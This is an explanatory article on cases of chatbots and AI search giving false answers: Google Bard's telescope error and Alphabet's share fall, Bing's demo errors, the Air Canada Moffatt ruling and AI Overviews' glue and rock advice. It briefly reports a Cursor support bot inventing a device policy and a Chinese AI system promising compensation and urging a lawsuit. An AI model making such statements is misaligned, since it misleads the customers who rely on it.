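# Corporate chatbot and AI search errors: the incidents and their consequences

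## How chatbots come to state falsehoods, and Google Bard's telescope error of February 2023

A chatbot is an automated system that answers a user's typed questions. Some chatbots follow a script that a company's staff wrote. Others use a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a vast body of writing. Chatbots of this second kind have multiplied since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies have offered them to customers and added them to search engines, and in both settings they sometimes produce falsehoods. A false statement that a language model presents as fact, without support in its sources, is usually called a hallucination.

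Chatbots produce false answers by the same process as true ones. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, explained in 2023 that a language model guesses which words are likely to follow one another in a given context. The program adds a word, then repeats the step with the longer text. No step checks whether the sentence is true. A wrong date can fit the surrounding words as well as the right one, and it appears in the same confident prose.

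In a retrieval-based system, software first fetches web pages or documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The material is more recent and a reader can check it, but the model still composes the sentences and can make errors. It may state something that no fetched page supports, garble a page that is correct, or repeat a page that is mistaken. The last of these is not strictly a hallucination, since a source does support the statement. These errors can look identical to a reader, as they did in the first famous case.

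### The advertisement of 6 February 2023

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) described Bard as an experimental service that ran on Google's own language model, LaMDA, and would draw on information from the web. He wrote that only "trusted testers" could use it for the first weeks. He suggested that Bard could, for example, help someone explain to a nine-year-old the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope, which had launched in December 2021.

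The same day, Google posted a short animated advertisement on Twitter in which a user typed that question. Bard answered with three bullet points. According to *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* (Howell, 2023), two were correct, one about green pea galaxies and the other about some galaxies 13 billion years old. The third credited the telescope with "the very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system.

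Astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004, using the European Southern Observatory's (ESO) Very Large Telescope in Chile. It showed 2M1207 b, an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) with about five times the mass of Jupiter. ESO released the image cautiously that September, under the title *Is This Speck of Light an Exoplanet?* (2004). Further images in early 2005 showed that gravity bound the object to its neighbour, a brown dwarf (a body too small to shine as a star does). ESO's *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005) confirmed the finding that April. NASA, the American space agency, also credits the Very Large Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet, in *2M1207 b* (2010).

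The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay, who publicly corrected the mistake, pointed out that an ordinary Google search for the first image of an exoplanet gave the right answer, as The Shortcut reported in *Google's new Bard AI fluffs its first demo with factual blunder*. Anyone at Google could therefore have caught the mistake, but apparently nobody ran that search. Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google's executives were due on stage in Paris to present the company's plans for AI. The advertisement was still up after the report, and Coulter and Bensinger (2023) reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that it had more than a million views.

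### Where the false sentence may have come from

Google did not identify a page behind the answer, either in its announcement or in its statement after the error. A good candidate is a post NASA (2022) published on 1 September 2022 under the headline "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". NASA opened the post with the words "For the first time" and went on to report that Webb had photographed an exoplanet directly. A careful reader takes this to mean the first time with Webb. Without the word "its", the headline would be close to Bard's third bullet point.

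If that is what happened, Bard misstated an accurate source. Further down in the same source, NASA contradicted Bard's claim by explaining that the Hubble Space Telescope had already captured direct images of exoplanets. The Very Large Telescope had also taken images of this same planet, HIP 65426 b, which astronomers discovered in 2017.

But people had already made the same mistake. Fox News reported in September 2022, in *NASA's James Webb releases first direct image of a planet outside our solar system*, that the picture was the first of its kind. A system that fetched that story, or had trained on text like it, could have repeated the error. The model may also have produced a likely-sounding sentence about a new telescope without drawing on any particular page. Carissa Véliz, of the University of Oxford, told *New Scientist* that such systems "are designed to give plausible answers",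 which is a different aim from giving true ones. A misreading of NASA is therefore only a reasonable guess at the cause.

A few writers defended Bard's sentence, but their defence is factually wrong. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* blamed the phrasing, arguing that Webb did take the first images of *a* planet outside the solar system, HIP 65426 b, which Payload said nobody had imaged before. The Chilean telescope had in fact photographed that planet years earlier. The Financial Times seems to have read the sentence the same way as Payload when it joked, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Google Bard's Public Mistake Worries Investors*, that Alphabet had lost some $50 billion because "mere meatsacks" could not understand the answer.

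### Was it a $100 billion mistake?

Reports of how far Alphabet's shares fell on 8 February range from 7% to 9%, mostly because they measure the fall at different times of day. Business Insider, in *Alphabet slides 9%* (2023), put the lowest price during trading at $98.04, a fall of 8.9%. The shares closed at $99.37, down 7.68%, according to Muchoki, in *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event*. (Muchoki gives this as the fall from that day's opening price, but it matches the fall from Tuesday's price of $107.64.) Quartz wrongly gave 9% as the fall at the close, and Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrongly reported that the shares had balanced out by then.

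Alphabet had about 12.81 billion shares, according to a stock analysis from the University of Iowa (2023). Each share had lost $8.27 by the close, which reduced the company's market value by about $106 billion. At the day's low, the loss was about $123 billion. The widely reported figure of $100 billion is therefore fair, but it is harder to say how much of the loss Bard's telescope error caused.

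Part of the fall had nothing to do with Google. Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been talking about further interest-rate rises, and the whole market dropped. Economists strip out such movements by working out an abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return that the market's move predicts. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the procedure as courts meet it. An expert studies a past period to estimate how the share usually moves with the market and its industry, then applies that relationship to the day in question. In its simplest form, with the market alone, the sum is:

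abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and it is close enough to zero to ignore for a single day. The University of Iowa analysis gives Alphabet a beta of 1.15, so when the market falls 1%, Alphabet tends to fall about 1.15%.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.11% that Wednesday, according to the Reuters closing report (Valetkevitch, 2023). The predicted return for Alphabet is 1.15 × −1.11%, or −1.28%. Subtracting that from Alphabet's actual return of −7.68% leaves an abnormal return of −6.40%, worth about $88 billion. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 1.68%. If the same beta holds for that index, the abnormal return is −5.75%, or about $79 billion.

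These figures are rough and depend on the choice of index. Alphabet was the biggest drag on both indexes that day, so each already includes part of Alphabet's fall. The problem is much worse with a narrower benchmark. The communication services sector, to which Alphabet belongs, lost 4.1%, and subtracting that would leave only 3.6 points for Alphabet, largely because Alphabet makes up so much of the sector. Johannesson and colleagues also warn of the opposite distortion, in which bad news for one company lifts a rival, and an index that includes the rival makes the first company's loss look more abnormal than it was. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% during the day before losing some of that gain, as iTnews Asia reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*.

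Even a perfectly measured abnormal return would only separate the effect of news about Google from the effect of news about the market. It could not separate the effects of different pieces of news about Google, and there were at least three: the error, the Paris event, and the new version of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used OpenAI's technology and which Microsoft had presented on Tuesday. Timing does not separate them either, because investors could know about all three by the time regular trading opened in the United States. According to Android Police, Google had scheduled the Paris event for 8:30 a.m. New York time, an hour before trading opened.

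Journalists and analysts on the day disagreed about why Alphabet's shares fell. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, blamed the chatbot's answer. CNBC blamed the event in its headline, *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023, copy in the AI Incident Database). Coulter and Bensinger of Reuters named both in their first sentence and added the worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Much of the later retelling drew on their story, but retellings tended to mention only the error.

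The Paris event is a fairly strong explanation for the fall. Google gave no details there of how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine, a day after Microsoft had said that a version of its own was already out. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore found "little incremental news" in the presentation and thought this might have contributed to the fall, according to a CNBC report kept in the AI Incident Database. Bing's launch on its own explains a Wednesday fall less well, since it had happened the day before, but it set the standard that the Paris event failed to meet. An article in The Conversation combined the three explanations, arguing that chatbots were known to make mistakes and that the botched advertisement was the last straw for investors who already doubted that Google could defend its search business.

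On Thursday, after the error had been widely reported, Alphabet's shares fell just over 4% more, bringing the two-day loss to $160 billion, according to KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* The S&P 500 fell 0.9% that day, according to Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 10, 2023* (2023), which leaves about three percentage points of Alphabet's fall unexplained by the wider market. Investors were presumably still revising their opinion of Google, which fits the second day's fall better than a $100 billion reaction to one sentence does.

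No published event study seems to have isolated the Bard error's effect on Alphabet's share price. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk to investors. That pattern across many companies cannot establish why one company's shares fell on a particular morning. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) nonetheless presents the loss of over $100 billion as a consequence of the error. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) more carefully says that the drop "closely coincided" with criticism of Google's readiness in AI, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

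The shares recovered in less than ten weeks, and by 17 April they stood at $108.87, above their price before the fall. In May Google presented a more conversational search engine and opened Bard to more people, and Alphabet gained $115 billion in value, Fortune (2023) reported. Investors were betting on Google's competitive position, as they had been in February. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak said the presentation had helped with an "AI overhang" on the stock.

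### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft's presentation of 7 February also contained mistakes, arguably worse ones. They only came out the following Monday, when Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, published *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). He complained that everyone had noticed Bard's error but nobody had noticed Bing's.

In the demonstration, Bing summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap. It gave Gap's operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, as 5.9%, but Mezha.Media noted that the figure in the report was 4.6%. It also wrote that Gap forecast growth in the low double digits, when the company had warned that sales could fall. In a comparison with a rival, Lululemon, it gave that company's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. In *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch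 demo*, CNBC checked the answers against the two companies' reports and found some numbers missing and others apparently made up.

Bing's wrong figures show more clearly than anything in the Bard case how a retrieval-based answer fails. The documents Bing was summarising contained the right figures, so a chatbot can retrieve an accurate source and still summarise it incorrectly.

Bing's critics also made a mistake. Bing had listed a short cord as a drawback of a pet-hair vacuum cleaner, and Brereton objected that the vacuum had no cord. The programmer Simon Willison repeated this on his blog, then apologised to Bing because a version with a 16-foot cord does exist.

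Microsoft's shares did not collapse after Brereton's post. Five days later, on 18 February, they were up 7.6% for the year, against 6.9% for Alphabet, according to the University of Maryland's *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023). These year-to-date figures could hide a dip of a few points after the post, so they prove little about investors' immediate reaction. Still, if investors were punishing false answers in demonstrations, Microsoft should have suffered at least as much as Google. Microsoft had less to lose, since search brought in only about 6% of its revenue, according to The Conversation. Its mistakes were also much harder to spot than a false claim about a famous telescope.

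### Google's response and what became of Bard

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the error "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its Trusted Tester programme. The spokesperson said outside feedback and internal testing would together ensure that Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". (Groundedness is the industry's word for whether an answer has support in reliable sources.) Google had made the same promise, word for word, in the announcement two days earlier, so the spokesperson was describing a plan that existed before the error.

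Bard continued to make errors after testing. In March, Fortune (2023) gave it practice mathematics questions for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Bard got between 50% and 75% of them wrong, and sometimes chose an answer that was not among the options. Google still widened access in May. In July, the head of Google's British business said that people could not trust Bard for accurate information (Prakash, 2023). Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck later sued the company for defamation over statements that Bard had generated about him.

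## Air Canada's chatbot and the tribunal ruling of 2024

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay back some of the money Jake Moffatt had spent relying on its chatbot's answer. Christopher Rivers wrote the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), as a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

### The chatbot's advice

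Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The site's chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada stated that its policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

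Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and, by Moffatt's account, was told that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee discussed claiming the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt booked a C$794.98 flight to Toronto for the next day and, on 16 November, booked a C$845.38 flight home for the 18th.

Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative replied on 8 February and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link to the correct page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

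### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone who owes a duty of care makes a careless false statement, and another person reasonably relies on it and loses money. Moffatt had to show that each of five things was more likely than not:

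1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was a business providing a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Rivers spent little time on this. The airline had already admitted the misleading words, and its own page contradicted them.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. Rivers held that a company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and that Air Canada had not done so with its chatbot.
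4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted this, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and pursued it diligently afterwards.

The finding of negligence is the least supported in the ruling. Rivers's reasons mostly concern whether Moffatt should have checked the linked page, which bears more on reliance than on how carefully Air Canada built or tested its chatbot. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, called the lack of explanation unfortunate. He suggested that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Air Canada gave Rivers no such information. However, the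 chatbot contradicted a page it linked to, which an ordinary check of the website could have caught.

### Why the airline's defences failed

Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. An employee represented the airline. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal scholars, pointed out that this tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent the parties, so sending an employee was not necessarily careless for so large a company.

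Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that "the chatbot is a separate legal entity", which he called a remarkable submission. He rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

The words "separate legal entity" are therefore Rivers's reading of the airline's position. Many retellings attribute the argument to Air Canada itself, including the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* and The Stack's *In “remarkable” court submission, Air Canada argued its chatbot is responsible*. The airline's tariff, the standing terms on which it carries passengers, bars any "agent, servant or representative" from changing or waiving those terms. This wording is so close to the airline's submission that the employee may have been relying on the clause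 to argue that a chatbot, like a check-in clerk, could not change the fare rules. In the email discussion, Barry Allan of the University of Otago wondered whether the argument came from defamation cases in which courts had held that Google was not responsible for automated search results, but the matching wording makes the tariff a more likely source.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another part of its website. Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Kirsten Thompson, of the law firm Dentons, concluded that a link to the real policy does not excuse a wrong summary of it. A court in Munich later rejected a similar argument about links in a case over false AI answers.

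The airline also relied on its tariff but did not file the relevant part. Rivers wrote that a "sophisticated litigant" should know it cannot prove a contract's terms merely by describing them. He did not decide whether the tariff would have protected the airline.

### The damages

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. He measured the loss as the price paid minus the market value, which he took to be the bereavement fare. Air Canada was best placed to prove what that fare had been, but it filed no evidence. Rivers therefore assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline (an adverse inference) and accepted the C$380 figure from the phone call.

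Moffatt had treated C$380 as the full cost of each flight. Rivers added the airport charges and taxes that a bereavement ticket would also have carried, which reduced the loss. Rivers also made two C$10 errors in the calculation, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

| Amount (C$) | In the decision | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for both flights | 1,630.36 | 1,640.36 |
| Bereavement price, Vancouver to Toronto | 474.23 | 464.23 |
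| Bereavement price, Toronto to Vancouver | 505.25 | 505.25 |
| Damages | 650.88 | 670.88 |

The first error is in the total of the two fares, C$794.98 and C$845.38. Correcting it alone would raise the damages to C$660.88. The second is in the price of the outbound flight at the reduced rate. C$380 plus C$62.12 in charges and C$22.11 in tax comes to C$464.23. Rivers also treated Moffatt's calculation of the loss as mistaken and changed it from C$880.36 to C$870.36, although Moffatt had subtracted correctly.

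The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The airline had offered Moffatt a C$200 goodwill coupon and apparently wanted it counted toward what it owed. Rivers refused because Moffatt said they had not accepted the coupon and Air Canada had no evidence that they had.

The award is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare. Someone who would have stayed at home has arguably lost more than the difference between two fares. Enman-Beech (2024), in the same email discussion, gave an account of the loss that fits the award better, in which the chatbot's answer led Moffatt to book without first applying for the bereavement fare and so to miss the discount.

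### Was it a hallucination?

Rivers made no finding that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. He noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and his general definition of a chatbot also fits a scripted one. The case is nevertheless now a standard example of an AI hallucination. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), for instance, reported it as an earlier case of a hallucinating AI chatbot.

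The limited evidence suggests that the chatbot was an older kind of program rather than a language model. An Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models already existed then, so the date is not conclusive, but few companies had offered them to customers. McMillan suggested that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prepared answers, one of which was wrong or out of date. The answer Moffatt received named a form and a 90-day limit, and it reads like something an employee wrote under an earlier policy.

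*Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) treats Air Canada's chatbot as a retrieval-based system because it returned an answer with a supporting link, though the paper acknowledges that the chatbot's technical details are not available. The link is weak evidence, because a scripted answer can contain one too. The error was probably an ordinary mistake in a script, although nobody outside the airline can be sure.

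### How much the ruling decides

The ruling carries little formal authority. A small-claims tribunal does not bind the courts, and Rivers decided this case on written submissions alone. Hedley (2024), who opened the email discussion, called it a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed".

Others in the discussion thought the result followed from ordinary law. Kelvin Low wrote that companies can use whatever technology they like to make statements, but should expect to be liable if those statements are false. Hoyle (2024), an English barrister, saw no difference between this chatbot and an FAQ page that displayed wrong information because of a software error. He added that even if the chatbot were a separate legal person, it would have apparent authority because Air Canada had put it on its website to answer customers. Under that legal principle, a business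 is bound by someone it presents as speaking for it.

The older cases support them. Sookman cited a 1972 American decision that held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had issued. He also cited a British Columbia judge who wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". An analysis in Travel Market Report found Rivers's approach consistent with American law as well. Hedley's criticism of the reasoning is fair, but it gives little reason to think Moffatt should have lost.

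The law is less settled when a language model produced the false statement. A company that bought its chatbot from an AI developer might try to bring the developer into the case. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question was whether the developer owes any duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. The developer could in turn blame the company for training the chatbot badly. Rivers did not have to consider these questions in Moffatt's case.

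### What the tariff or a disclaimer might have changed

The tariff would have helped Air Canada show what its rule was. Under Rule 110 of its *Domestic Tariff* (2024), Air Canada must sell a bereavement ticket "prior to travel", and the customer must provide proof of the death before the airline issues the ticket. Air Canada published that edition after the ruling but had last revised Rule 110 in 2018, so the rule already applied when Moffatt booked.

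The linked page was less clear. It excluded requests made after travel was complete, and Moffatt applied on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so on one reading the request was in time. Rivers did not discuss this point, and the airline would have won it under the tariff.

Even so, the tariff probably would not have won the case for Air Canada. Moffatt's complaint was that the chatbot had misdescribed the rule, and Air Canada could not rebut that by proving what the rule was. The clause about agents would not have helped either, because Moffatt could claim damages for a misleading statement without showing that the chatbot had changed the contract. Enman-Beech thought Moffatt might also have argued that fine print was not part of the contract where it conflicted with the chatbot's express statements. According to Hoyle, a term that let a trader tell consumers untruths with impunity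 would probably be unfair under English law, and so not binding.

A clear disclaimer might have made more difference, because it bears on whether Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Air Canada does not seem to have invoked one. Sookman noted that companies commonly disclaim liability for AI errors in their terms of service, and asked in National Magazine whether a person can reasonably rely on an AI system they know is unreliable. McMillan recommended disclaimers but warned that they may not fully protect a company.

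A warning beside the chatbot's answer, telling customers to confirm the fare rules by phone before booking, would have given Air Canada a real argument. A sentence deep in the website's terms would have helped much less, because Rivers did not expect Moffatt to check even a page one click away.

### How others have used the ruling

Lawyers have cited the case outside Canada. Mary Young, an English lawyer, used it as an example in an article summarised in New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount*. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) begins its discussion of South African law with the case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examines how English law applies to new technology, has also considered liability for chatbots' false statements. Pinsent Masons reported its conclusion that such statements can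 give rise to liability for negligent misrepresentation or defamation.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) uses the case to examine whether insurance would cover such a loss. According to the paper, Air Canada's fare policy was correct, but nothing tied the chatbot's answers to it. A company in that position may believe it has the risk under control but lack the evidence to support an insurance claim. Several kinds of liability insurance might apply, but the company could rely on them only if their wording covered false chatbot answers and did not exclude the loss.

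By mid-2026 the trade press was stating the lesson confidently, as in the subtitle of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), "You Own What Your Chatbot Says". That is a fair summary of Moffatt's case, but no later court decision seems to have relied on the ruling, and a Chinese court has reached a different result on different facts.

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he showed that this was wrong, the system promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation for any error and suggested that he sue, according to Sixth Tone. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Gowling WLG explained that Chinese courts consider whether the provider was at fault, and do not treat an AI system's promise of compensation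 as the provider's own.

Neither Rivers nor the Hangzhou court treated the software as a legal person. The more important difference between the cases is the purpose of the chatbots. Air Canada's was meant to explain the airline's fares to its customers, and the airline could check the answers against its own rules. Liang had asked a general question about a university that the chatbot's developer did not run.

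### Cursor's invented login policy

A closer parallel to Moffatt's case came in April 2025, and this time the company confirmed that AI was responsible. Some users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by the American company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support, and an AI support bot called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new policy, which did not exist. eWeek quoted the email as stating that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

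The story spread quickly among programmers. Goldman wrote of "a wave of cancellations" but gave no figures and elsewhere mentioned only reports of users cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

Truell did not try to distance the company from the bot's answer. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report that the developer who had raised the problem got a refund and that Cursor began to label AI-written support emails. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which operation finishes first. It occurred on slow connections, and Cursor fixed it.

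## Google's AI Overviews and the glue-on-pizza answer of May 2024

Air Canada and Cursor used automated answers for questions about their own services, while Google used them for questions on any subject. On 14 May 2024, at its annual developer conference, Google announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States. These are summaries, written by a version of Google's Gemini language model, that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. Barrabi (2024) reported in the New York Post that Google expected the feature to reach more than a billion people by the end of the year.

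Quartz reported that within about a week, users were sharing screenshots of strange and sometimes dangerous answers. The two most famous recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. The technology blogger Gruber (2024) recorded another, which correctly stated that gasoline does not cook spaghetti faster but then offered a recipe for spaghetti cooked with gasoline. The recipe came from another AI system. *Google's AI search setback*, published by Platformer, mentioned an answer that only 17 American presidents had been white and that one had been Muslim.

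### How two jokes became search answers

Google's AI Overview answered the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" by suggesting adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce for "more tackiness". Readers soon found the likely source, an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit by a user called "fucksmith", in a thread about cheese sliding off pizza. The commenter preferred Elmer's school glue, "but any glue will work as long as it's non-toxic", as quoted in The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. The commenter also promised "a little unique flavor", so most people would have recognized the comment as a joke.

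404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* linked the answer to a deal under which Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its content. The link is weaker than the headline suggests, because the comment had been on the public web for 11 years and Google's search engine could have found it without the deal. Reddit users joked that Google had trained its AI on such posts, but the answer was so close to a single comment that the software more likely fetched the thread and the model reworded it.

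The rocks answer took a longer route:

1. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, published an article in which geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock per day.
2. ResFrac, a geological software company, reposted part of the article in 2021 because the photograph showed one of its advisers.
3. In May 2024 someone asked Google "how many rocks should i eat", a question that hardly any serious page discusses.
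4. The system found ResFrac's page, and the model paraphrased it as fact.

The overview barely changed the wording of its source. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) describes rocks as a source of "vitamins and minerals critical to digestive health", and the overview said they contain "minerals and vitamins that are important for digestive health". The overview also warned that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine, which is not in ResFrac's excerpt, so the model had probably combined the joke with another page. ResFrac later added a note to its post welcoming "our AI visitors".

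Removing The Onion from Google's news sources, which Platformer suggested would help a lot, would not have prevented this answer, because the overview linked to ResFrac, an ordinary company website.

### Real answers and faked screenshots

Google acknowledged both the glue and the rocks answers. Platformer's reporter had confirmed a version of the rocks answer that recommended eating one to three a day. Google also said people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots, and it denied that AI Overviews had ever given the dangerous answers in circulation about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression.

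One widely shared screenshot showed an overview suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Quartz listed it as a real answer in an article that also reported Google's denial, and did not mention the contradiction.

Google told people to check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves. This was a poor test by then because Google was already removing bad answers, and the rocks answer was gone by the time Platformer published its article. Google's denial therefore rests mostly on its own word, though it is easier to believe because Google admitted the two most embarrassing answers in the same statement.

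### Google's explanation

Google first blamed "extremely rare queries". Platformer objected that questions about presidents or cheese on pizza are ordinary. On 30 May Liz Reid, a Google vice president, published a fuller explanation. She wrote that overviews work differently from chatbots because the model is tied to the search engine's ranking systems, and that they "only show information that is backed up by top web results". According to Google, this meant they "generally don't 'hallucinate'".

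Reid said errors usually happened because the system misread the query, misread a nuance of language on a web page, or had little good information to work with. The last case is a data void, where the web has so little serious material on a question that jokes or errors can dominate what the system retrieves.

The rocks answer fits this explanation well. Reid wrote that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few websites that addressed it. The glue answer also had a source, so it was not strictly a hallucination. But a data void does not explain it, because the question was about a common cooking problem. Google's system had chosen a bad source, which Reid attributed to "sarcastic or troll-y content" in forums.

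The explanation works less well for overviews that misstate their sources. Reid acknowledged "a small number of cases" of this, and more have come to light since. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own list, which included him. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar overview that cited the right tourism website but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. In a case covered in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), a Munich court found that an overview had made claims that appeared in none of its linked sources. Overviews therefore make the same kinds of error as other retrieval-based systems.

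Google's phrase "top web results" overstates how highly the cited sources rank. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about 30% of the domains that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Those domains were slightly more credible on average than the cited ones that did appear there, so the problem is more with Google's description than with the answers.

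### What Google changed

Reid wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements. She listed several:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, and less use of satire and humour;
- limits on user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could produce misleading advice;
- restrictions on overviews for types of query where they had proved less helpful;
- further restrictions for health queries.

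She added that Google already aimed not to show overviews for "hard news topics".

The limits on user-generated content may have had some effect. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the links in overviews led to social media, forums and video sites, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of results. Reddit accounted for less than 1% of the links in overviews, but it was the fourth most-cited source in a test that used obscure factual questions.

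A filter for satire does not stop false claims that are presented seriously. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that placed him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google was listing him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. His post had filled a data void, a subject on which hardly anyone else had written. Google replied that most such examples were unrealistic searches.

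Google seems to have loosened its policy on news. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reported that Google had begun putting its Top Stories box inside overviews for up to a fifth of news searches. Google might still argue that these are not "hard news".

### One violation per 7 million queries

Reid also gave a figure that sounds like an error rate. She wrote that Google had found a content-policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. For a billion unique queries, that is:

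1,000,000,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 143 violations

The figure covers overviews that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's content rules, so one that gave the wrong opening date for a museum would not count. It includes only the violations that Google found, and it counts each unique query once, however many people typed it. Reid wrote only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google already showed, and she gave no accuracy figure for either.

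### How accurate overviews are now

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the error rate of AI Overviews and published the results in April 2026. The Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Engadget's *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (Bonk, June 2026) mentions a "recent study" that is apparently this one.

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software typed each question into Google and collected the overview and the passages it cited. One language model judged whether the overview had answered the question correctly, and a second, Oumi's own, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. Staff checked small samples of these judgements by hand.

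Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct overviews that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi calculated that only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported.

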